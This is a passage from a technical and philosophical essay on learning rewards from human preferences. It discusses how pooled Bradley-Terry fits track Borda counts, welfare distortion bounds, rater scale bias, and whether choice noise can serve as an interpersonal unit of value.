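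Different mixes of people can also produce the same choice shares. If 100 people choose A 60 per cent of the time overall, it could be that 60 of them always choose A and 40 never do, or that each person chooses A 60 per cent of the time. It could also be that 20 prefer A and the other 80 have no preference but must choose, so they pick at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous two-way choices cannot separate stable types of people from forced answers like these, so a better estimator would not help. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should establish whether an answer reflects any preference before they decide how to combine it with others.

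Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the three populations. The two camps would repeat their answers every time, the 100 waverers 52 per cent of the time, and the population with 80 random pickers 60 per cent of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of types in models where reward is a weighted sum of known features. Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying types requires rankings of three or more answers. The two claims are compatible if Raheja and Pochhi rule out only single comparisons per person, because a ranking of three also reveals several of one person's preferences together. Neither paired comparisons nor rankings put people's utilities on a common scale unless the learner also assumes that everyone has the same β.

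### A pooled reward counts votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when people disagree, a pooled Bradley–Terry model used in language-model training ranks options by their *Borda count*. This voting score is the share of people who prefer an option to another, averaged over all the other options. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematical identity behind this result to Zermelo's work on tournaments.

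Suppose every option has its own free reward and the learner compares all pairs equally often. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives, for each option $x$,

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \sigma\bigl(r(x)-r(y)\bigr) \;=\; \sum_{y \neq x} P(x \text{ over } y),$$

where $P$ is the share of people who choose $x$ over $y$. The right-hand side is the Borda count times the number of rivals. An option with a higher total on the right must have a higher reward on the left, so the two rankings agree. The proof assumes nothing about the size of anyone's utility, since only the shares appear in it.

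The fitted difference between A and B can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose we add a third answer, C. The sixty people rank the answers A, B, C and the forty rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and always beats C, an average of 70 per cent. B's fitted reward is now 0.31 higher than A's, whereas before C was added A's was 0.41 higher, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that adding such copies can also shift the fitted rewards.

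Pooling can hide strong preferences completely. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses shares like these to show that no single reward can fit every pair. The paper assumes the same noise level for everyone but puts no limit on individual utilities. The best pooled fit gives all three answers the same reward, as it would if nobody cared which answer they got.

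*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO, which trains directly on preferences, also follows the vote count. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not think the discount on strong preferences is always bad, because a system that catered to whoever held the most extreme views could be dangerous.

### How much welfare the pooled fit can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds the loss. It defines *distortion* as the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the learned policy's average utility, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means that people may get half the average utility that was possible. The paper assumes everyone has the same β and each person's utility for each option lies between 0 and 1. The second assumption limits how much one person's stakes can exceed another's, and β then measures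 how consistently someone chooses an option worth 1 to them over one worth 0.

If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. The pooled Bradley–Terry fit has a distortion of at most $D^2$, if nothing restricts the policy that the developer trains on it.

| β | Chance of choosing 1 over 0 | Loss no method can rule out ($D$) | Most the pooled fit can lose ($D^2$) |
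|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The possible loss grows as people become more consistent. At β = 1, the chance of choosing an option is nearly proportional to its advantage, so the share of choices roughly measures average utility. At β = 10, small and large advantages produce almost the same choices.

The proof uses a population much like the 60/40 one. In an example with β = 5, 20 per cent of people value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, while 80 per cent value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. Every option, including A, then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so no method can pick out A from these data, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other option is 0.08.

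*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee, $D$. It skips fitting a reward and looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of answers, that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. But it doesn't recover anyone's stakes, and in the 60/40 case it also always chooses A.

Developers usually keep the trained model close to a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that the pooled fit can do far worse under this constraint, with distortion that grows exponentially with β, or has no limit if some pairs come up much more often than others. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under the same constraint. These are all worst-case results, and they don't show how much welfare real populations lose.

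### Fitting each person separately

A learner with many answers from each person can fit each person's rewards separately and then add them. Suppose one person chooses A over B 95 times out of 100, and another chooses B over A 70 times out of 100. With β = 1 for both, the fitted differences are 2.94 in favour of A and 0.85 in favour of B, so the sum favours A by 2.1.

The more consistent person gets about 3.5 times as much influence, either because she cares more or because she just chooses more carefully. If her β is more than 3.5 times the other person's, the sum should favour B. One can defend a shared β by holding that a just noticeable difference matters equally whoever notices it, but that is an ethical premise that the choices can't establish.

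Fitting each person separately also fails in the 60/40 example. Nobody there ever errs, so every fitted reward difference is infinite and the sum is undefined. If the learner caps each difference at 1, the average favours A by 0.2, which again does not reflect the minority's tenfold stakes.

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many times each person must answer the same question before the learner can rank options by average utility. They assume a known β that everyone shares, utilities between 0 and 1, and independent repeated answers. If the learner caps each person's fitted difference at 1 and averages the results, the number of repeats has to grow with the inverse square of the smallest gap between two options' averages. The cap biases the average because it reduces overestimates of large differences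 without correcting underestimates.

One of their better methods drops the cap and changes how the learner converts wins into rewards. For someone who chooses A in $W$ of $d$ comparisons, it replaces the usual $\ln\bigl(W/(d-W)\bigr)/\beta$ with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\bigl(H_W - H_{d-W}\bigr), \qquad H_k = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k, \quad H_0 = 0.$$

At β = 1, five wins out of five give an estimated reward difference of 2.28 instead of infinity. The remaining bias shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of one over the gap. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

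Existing data rarely contain enough repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite LM Arena, a website where people compare language models, where 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each across all questions. Repeats may also be less informative than the theory assumes, because someone who remembers their last answer will probably give it again and so appear more certain than they are.

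*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead uses decision times to recover the average strength of people's preferences, even if they disagree. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so it would underestimate the strength of a cautious minority's preferences.

### Raters who use a scale differently

Developers can also ask people to rate how good each answer is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for this kind of feedback, partly because most preference data sets contain only one comparison of each pair. Ratings would let the forty people report that they care ten times as much, if everyone used the scale the same way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected ratings from 1 to 5, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s among each rater's scores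 ranged from 10 to 81 per cent.

*PEBS* corrects for such habits without retraining the reward model. For each rater, it fits an offset for how generous the rater is overall and a slope for how many points the rater adds per extra unit of predicted reward. It then moves both estimates towards the population average, and moves them further when the rater's own ratings leave them more uncertain. The weight on a rater's own estimate is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance between raters and $V$ is the sampling variance of that estimate. If the two variances are equal, the result is halfway between the rater's own estimate and the average.

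On PRISM, a data set with ratings from 0 to 100, this reduced the typical error in predicting the held-out ratings of 1,394 people from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or by 8.58 per cent. On ratings of how harmful content is, the reduction was 9.66 per cent. Adjusting only the offsets on PRISM reduced the error by 7.46 per cent, so most of the gain there came from allowing for generous and harsh raters. That part of the gain is irrelevant to stakes, because an offset cancels when one person's ratings of two answers are compared.

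The correction made predictions worse for 28.1 per cent of raters. Estimates for raters with few ratings move furthest towards the average, which is a problem if those raters hold unusual views, and the method is unreliable with fewer than five ratings per person. The correction also can't improve the predicted order of two answers, since a positive slope doesn't change it, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3 per cent with and without the correction.

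*PEBS* also cannot determine why slopes differ. Suppose one rater gives two answers 80 and 40, and another gives the same answers 60 and 50. The first rater's slope is four times as large. She may care four times as much about the difference, or she may like to use the whole scale. The correction predicts her next rating equally well in both cases. Adding up the raw ratings gives her four times the other rater's influence, while dividing by the slopes first gives them equal influence.

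## Whether choice noise is a defensible unit of value

It is hard to tell why raters' slopes differ. This is an instance of a problem that the economist William Stanley Jevons described in the nineteenth century. In a passage that Narens and Luce (1983) quote, he wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if it held "in a like ratio in all directions".

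Noisy choices alone can't determine the scale of the commuter's rewards, because multiplying every reward by a thousand and dividing β by a thousand leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A learner that uses the same β for every reward hypothesis rules out such a change in β, and whether it should depends on what the reward numbers represent.

On the *evidence reading*, reward has a unit that doesn't depend on choice noise, such as a dollar or a certain amount of pleasure. β is then a fact about the commuter, and a designer can be wrong about it. If the learner knows β, a contrary choice by the commuter is ordinary evidence that she has little at stake.

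On the *convention reading*, reward has no such unit. The numbers within a hypothesis have meaning only relative to one another. The shared β makes numbers from different hypotheses comparable by setting an exchange rate between them, which may be fair or useful but can't be true or false.

The arithmetic is the same on both readings. With a scale of 100 at β = 1, the commuter's three train rides in 20 mornings show, on the evidence reading, that the bus is not worth 100 units more to her than the train. On the convention reading, they rule out only that she chooses almost without error, and the bus may still matter enormously to her if her β is low. One can find out which reading a designer holds by asking whether the commuter's β might have been lower if she had valued speed. A designer who answers "possibly" needs evidence about β, while one who finds the question meaningless needs a reason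 for choosing this exchange rate over another.

### When a contrary choice is evidence about the stakes

The best argument for the evidence reading is that people reason this way all the time, and often successfully. Suppose a woman says she will lose her job if she misses the 8:10, and then misses it three times in a month. Her friends conclude that her job was never at risk, or that she doesn't much want it. They have a rough idea of how often people slip up when a job depends on it, because they have seen other cases where they knew the stakes.

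A learner that uses choice noise as its unit of value needs a scale on which the noise stays the same size. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) considers one model in which noise affects a gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum a person finds just as good as the gamble, and another in which it affects expected utility. Noise that is constant in dollars can vary in utility. Suppose the value of money grows with the logarithm of wealth. Noise of $10 is then ten times larger in utility for someone with $1,000 than for someone with $10,000, so two people with the same β per dollar differ tenfold in β per unit of utility. If noise grows with the range of payoffs, β may not be constant in either unit.

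Contrary choices also have causes unrelated to the stakes. If the commuter doesn't know that the bus has free seats, she will take the train however much she values a seat. She may also go to the station out of habit, without thinking. If a ticket app puts the two buttons too close together, she will sometimes buy the wrong ticket, and how often depends on the size of the buttons. Weakness of will can even reverse the expected pattern. Some people keep smoking after a heart attack, when they have the most to lose. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add framing effects, anchoring and misjudgments of very small and very large probabilities. They argue that noisy rationality can't account for such errors because the errors are systematic.

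Even a slight suspicion of this kind removes most of the penalty on high stakes, as did the 1 per cent chance that the commuter didn't know about the bridge. Suppose the learner is 99 per cent sure that the commuter's errors follow the logistic curve with β = 1, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that she boards the wrong vehicle on 15 per cent of mornings, whatever the stakes. The 20 mornings then make a scale of 100 about 100 times less likely than the best-fitting scale of 1.73, compared with more than $10^{126}$ times under the logistic curve alone. With equal prior probabilities, the scale of 100 contributes more than half as much to the mixture as the scale of 1.73, and a scale of 1,000 contributes nearly six times as much. The strength of the evidence against large scales therefore comes mostly from the learner's confidence in the noise curve.

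A person who makes no slips may still choose something other than what she would value on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a choice reflects how someone weighed her reasons at the time. A smoker who lights a cigarette after every meal is almost perfectly consistent, so a learner would fit a large reward to smoking, even though the smoker may wish she had never started.

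*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* gives an example that involves neither slips nor regret. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. The two choice frequencies are about the same, so the fitted reward differences are too. Even if "nearly everyone" meant 99 per cent for the spelling error and 99.99 per cent for the medical error, the logistic model would give reward differences of 4.6 and 9.2, so the medical error would count only twice as much as the spelling error.

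The evidence reading is most convincing when the choices are familiar, the person is well informed and someone has measured the noise in her choices in the relevant unit. These conditions may hold for choices about ticket prices, but hardly for choices about the survival of a bridge.

### Counting noticeable steps

The convention reading has an older defence in welfare economics, where the problem is adding up different people's gains and losses. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in just perceivable increments. One increment lasting one unit of time counts as one, whoever feels it. Edgeworth called the equality of these increments "a first principle incapable of proof" and compared it to the rule in probability theory that treats indistinguishable cases as equally likely.

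Edgeworth was thinking of felt pleasure. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes the people in his theory as "quasi-Fechnerian" functions, after Gustav Fechner, who measured sensations by counting noticeable steps. Applying the idea to choices requires a further assumption, because someone can choose very consistently between two things that give her almost the same pleasure.

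Edgeworth also accepted the rule's uncomfortable consequence that people who get more pleasure than others from the same means should be given more, because this produces the greatest total. He endorsed equal shares among people equally capable of pleasure. He also endorsed them in a famine, because he thought no amount of refined pleasure could make up for extreme privation.

Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, derived the rule from a principle about majorities. If at least half of the population noticeably prefers one situation to another, and nobody noticeably prefers the reverse, society should prefer it too. Suppose a change makes Ana and Ben better off by a step just too small to notice, and makes Cleo and Dan worse off by such a step. If the gains were slightly larger, society should prefer the change, and if the losses were slightly larger, society should reject it, so society should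 be indifferent to the change as it stands. A second change makes Ana and Cleo better off by a step and Ben and Dan worse off by a step. Ben and Cleo are now back where they started, while Ana has gained two steps and Dan has lost two. Society should still be indifferent, so a step for Ana must count as much as a step for Dan.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule from an axiom about one person at a time. They start from the fact that people can't tell very similar options apart. A coffee drinker doesn't notice one extra grain of sugar, or the next one, but does notice a spoonful. Person $i$ therefore strictly prefers $x_i$ to $y_i$ only if the difference in utility, $u_i(x_i)-u_i(y_i)$, is greater than that person's just noticeable difference, $\delta_i$. Society has a threshold of its own, $\delta_0$. The axiom,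 called *Consistency*, requires that

$$(z_{-i},x_i)\succ_0(z_{-i},y_i)\quad\text{if and only if}\quad x_i\succ_i y_i,$$

where $\succ_i$ is the person's strict preference, $\succ_0$ is society's, and $z_{-i}$ is what everyone else has. In words, if a change affects only one person, society prefers it when she noticeably prefers it, and is indifferent when she can't tell the difference.

The requirement of indifference does most of the work. It means that raising anyone's utility by one just noticeable difference must bring society exactly to its own threshold, no matter who that person is or what the others have. Adding up such steps gives

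$$u_0(x)=c+\sum_i\frac{\delta_0}{\delta_i}\,u_i(x_i)$$

for any set of allocations that differ by whole numbers of steps for each person. Each person's weight is thus the inverse of their just noticeable difference. If society could care about changes that the affected person doesn't notice, it could give some people more weight than this, and its preferences would not have to take the form of a sum at all.

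The best argument for this rule is that it supports some widely shared moral judgments. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that a disabled driver is likely to notice every extra 100 metres from a parking space, while other drivers may not. A starving person notices the bread that ten cents buys, but someone who spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice another dollar. Counting steps therefore favours reserved parking and progressive taxes without a separate assumption about whose needs are greater.

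The rule also has odd consequences. Suppose one change gives Ana 0.6 of a step and another gives Ben 0.6 of a step. Consistency makes society indifferent to either change alone. Together they add up to 1.2 steps, so society prefers to make both, although neither person notices anything. Now suppose Ana gains 1.1 steps from a change and Ben loses 0.9. The net gain of 0.2 is below society's threshold, so society is indifferent, whereas Ng's majority principle requires it to prefer the change. In *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity*, Alexandrie (2023) proves that consistency is incompatible with Ng's principle, and also with the principle that society should be indifferent to two changes together if it is indifferent to each separately.

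In a 2024 comparison of the two derivations, Ng argues that they lead to the same sum. He accepts Consistency only if people care solely about their own consumption and nothing else varies. For other cases, he proposes a variant that holds everyone else's utility fixed, rather than everyone else's consumption. Alexandrie notes that the impossibility results apply to this variant too.

In the logistic model, the just noticeable difference at the usual 75 per cent threshold is ln 3 when β is 1, and for any β it is

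$$\delta=\frac{\ln 3}{\beta}\approx\frac{1.10}{\beta}.$$

Dividing a person's rewards by $\delta$ is therefore the same as multiplying them by β and by a constant that is the same for everyone. For example, the commuter took the bus on 17 of 20 mornings, which places the bus about 1.6 steps above the train. A developer who sets β = 1 for each person and adds up the fitted rewards follows Edgeworth's rule, perhaps without knowing it.

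If everyone's errors follow the logistic curve, the choice of threshold doesn't affect the relative weights. Raising it from 75 to 90 per cent, for example, exactly doubles every just noticeable difference. The threshold matters if the curves have different shapes. Someone who errs at least 5 per cent of the time, however large the difference, never reaches a 96 per cent threshold, so her just noticeable difference would be infinite and her weight would be zero.

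### Putting hypotheses in the place of persons

None of these economists wrote about a learner that is uncertain about what one person values, so applying their rule to rival hypotheses about that person's values is an analogy and needs its own argument.

Work on moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when one is unsure which ethical theory is right, provides a precedent. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats this formally as a problem of social welfare, with theories in the place of people. The most influential proposal in the field is to multiply each theory's evaluation of an action by one's confidence in the theory and add the results, which is also how the learner forms its mixture. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that the sum goes wrong if one theory counts in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", and questions whether theories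 as different as utilitarianism and deontology have a common scale. It suggests combining comparable theories and treating the others separately.

Choice noise can serve as a unit for reward hypotheses but not for moral theories, which make no choices. Dividing a reward hypothesis's fitted product by ln 3 gives the number of noticeable steps in one unit of shape. For the ten mornings when the commuter chose between pairs of routes, that number was 1.26 under the comfort hypothesis and 0.37 under the speed hypothesis.

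We can adapt Consistency by putting each hypothesis in the place of a person and the learner in the place of society. If two plans differ in value only under the speed hypothesis, the learner should prefer the plan that the commuter would noticeably prefer if that hypothesis were true, and should be indifferent if she wouldn't notice the difference.

The first part is hard to reject, because the preferred plan is better if the speed hypothesis is true and no worse if it is false. The part about indifference has to change, because it ignores probability. As it stands, one step under a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million would move the learner as much as one step under a hypothesis that is almost certain. The obvious repair is to multiply each step by the probability of its hypothesis. If hypothesis $i$ has posterior probability $p_i$, reward $r_i$ and rationality coefficient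 $\beta_i$, the learner then maximises

$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{r_i}{\delta_i}=\frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_i p_i\,\beta_i\,r_i.$$

This ranks plans the same way as the ordinary mixture when the learner fits every hypothesis with the same β. But the repair weakens the argument, because it assumes that steps under different hypotheses have equal value. In the original theorem, Consistency implies both the sum and the equal value of everyone's steps. Here, only the sum is derived, from maximising expected reward.

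Fairness can support that assumption when the comparison is between people. Argenziano and Gilboa describe their axiom as "one person, one jnd", and a society that counted Ben's steps for less than Ana's would treat Ben unfairly. This argument doesn't extend to hypotheses about a single commuter, because a hypothesis can't be treated unfairly. If the speed hypothesis is false, the commuter loses nothing when the learner gives it little weight.

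Edgeworth's comparison with equally likely cases works better. If the learner has no reason to think that a noticeable step would matter more to the commuter under one hypothesis than under another, it can reasonably count the steps equally. But this is only a default, and the learner may well have reason to depart from it. For example, if she values speed, her steps may be wide only because she was rushed, and each step might then matter more to her. Also, Ben really does have wide steps, whereas a false hypothesis has wide steps partly because it describes the commuter badly.

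A designer could instead argue that the commuter's ability to tell better options from worse ones is the same whatever she values. That is a claim about her psychology, so it falls under the evidence reading, and the designer would need evidence for it.

### Fine discrimination and importance

Argenziano and Gilboa raise a difficult case against their own rule. Two people are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. One is a connoisseur, who perceives many steps between the wines, while the other perceives few or none. The rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle, although being able to tell two things apart doesn't make the difference between them important. This allocation seems unfair, especially if the connoisseur developed a refined taste by being rich enough to drink good wine.

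They reply that people can educate their taste. In their model, someone who drinks an amount $w$ of the good wine in the first of two periods has a sensitivity in the second period of

$$A+B\,(1-e^{-w}),$$

where $A$ is the person's initial sensitivity and $B$ is their ability to learn. The good wine adds sensitivity × ln(1 + amount) to their utility in each period. Argenziano and Gilboa conclude that the greatest total requires giving the less sensitive person some of the good wine in the first period, as an investment.

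Whether it does depends on the numbers. Suppose there is one unit of good wine in each period, the connoisseur has a fixed sensitivity of 1, and the other person starts at 0. If $B$ is 3, the total is still greatest when the connoisseur gets all the good wine in both periods. If $B$ is 4, it is greatest when the other person gets it all. More periods would strengthen the case for education, as Argenziano and Gilboa say, but the rule would still favour whoever can produce the greatest number of noticeable steps, so someone who could never learn to tell the wines apart would get no good wine.

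The point about education predates their defence and began as an objection. The early socialist William Thompson argued that differences in capacity for happiness come from education, and concluded that shares should be equal. Edgeworth replied that nobody would maintain this "in face of what is known about heredity".

The objection also applies to a single person. Suppose the commuter chooses fonts with near-perfect consistency but chooses health insurance almost at random because she can't understand the policies. If the learner counts steps, her choice of font matters more than her choice of insurance. Explaining the policies would make her insurance choices more consistent and raise the number of steps, so it makes sense to inform her before inferring what she values. But the count would then depend on how good the explanation was, and a clearer leaflet would make her appear to care more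 about insurance.

### Gambles and common goods as units

Choices between gambles are the standard alternative to counting steps. They fix relative values within a hypothesis even if the person choosing never errs, but they provide no unit that applies across hypotheses.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a unit in something that everyone values. Their measuring good can be an ordinary commodity or a "virtual" one, meaning any rule $\varphi_t$ for adding $t$ units of something to a situation, provided that adding $t$ units and then $s$ units is the same as adding $t+s$ at once. It serves as the unit of a utility function $u$ if

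$$u(\varphi_t(x))=u(x)+t$$

for every situation $x$ and every feasible $t$. Several people's utilities are comparable if the same good is a unit for all of them. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies only on such comparisons, and otherwise meets standard conditions on social choice, must add up the utilities. They don't claim that the numbers measure what anyone feels, only that it is consistent to treat them as amounts of the same thing.

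If people disagree so much that no change from some situation would please all of them, no good can serve as a common unit for their utilities. A learner that knows only about the bus and the train has the same problem, because any change that is better under the comfort hypothesis is worse under the speed hypothesis. It needs outcomes that are ranked the same way under both hypotheses, such as a taxi ride (always best) and being stranded (always worst).

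Suppose the comfort hypothesis assigns a reward of 0 to being stranded, 1 to the train, 2 to the bus and 10 to the taxi. The speed hypothesis assigns 0 to being stranded, 1 to the bus, 3 to the train and 4 to the taxi. The two hypotheses are equally likely, and the learner must choose between the bus and the train. The table shows three goods that could serve as the unit.

| What the good adds | Bus minus train, comfort | Bus minus train, speed | Average | Learner chooses |
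|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chance of the taxi instead of being stranded | +0.10 | −0.50 | −0.20 | train |
| A chance of the train instead of being stranded | +1.00 | −0.67 | +0.17 | bus |
| A proportional increase in the chances of everything better than being stranded | +0.69 | −1.10 | −0.20 | train |

All three goods are improvements under both hypotheses, but they don't all lead to the same choice. Using the first as the unit gives each hypothesis the same range from best to worst, a method economists call relative utilitarianism. Using the last means taking the logarithm of each reward, so when the hypotheses are equally likely, the planner maximises the product of the rewards. Caradonna and Raines show that for a sufficiently varied group of people who choose between gambles by expected utility, the only common units are shifts of probability like those in the first two rows, proportional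 changes like the one in the last row, and mixtures of the two. The planner therefore can't choose a unit from preferences alone and needs an economic or moral reason as well.

Money is the most familiar candidate for a unit of value. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, five people stated how much they would pay to replace one language-model answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 55.92 per cent lower squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because only the first model had trained on the kind of number it had to predict. The amounts were also hypothetical. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, as the method does, introduces a second convention, because it assumes that everyone's concerns vary equally in strength.

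Sums of money can also fail to be comparable in Caradonna and Raines's sense. In one of their examples, three households face two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. Adding up the households' utilities in a common unit favours one reform, but adding up their monetary gains and losses at fixed reference prices favours the other.

When a learner is uncertain about one person, a common good is more useful for justifying a shared β than for replacing β. Suppose a hot dinner has the same value $v$ to the commuter under the comfort and speed hypotheses, and the learner has seen her choose many times between having one and going without. Fitting these choices gives the same product $m = βv$ under both hypotheses, so β must be $m/v$ under both. The shared β then follows from the shared value of dinner, provided that she is as noisy about dinners as she is about transport. A designer who can't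 say whether β should be the same under two hypotheses may still be able to judge whether a dinner would be worth the same.

That view could be wrong. If the commuter would enjoy dinner only half as much under the speed hypothesis, the same choices imply that β is twice as high under that hypothesis, and her rewards for fast transport are half as large as the learner estimated. A common good doesn't answer Jevons either, because the learner can rule out that she cares a thousand times more about everything, including dinner, only by assuming in advance how much dinner is worth to her.
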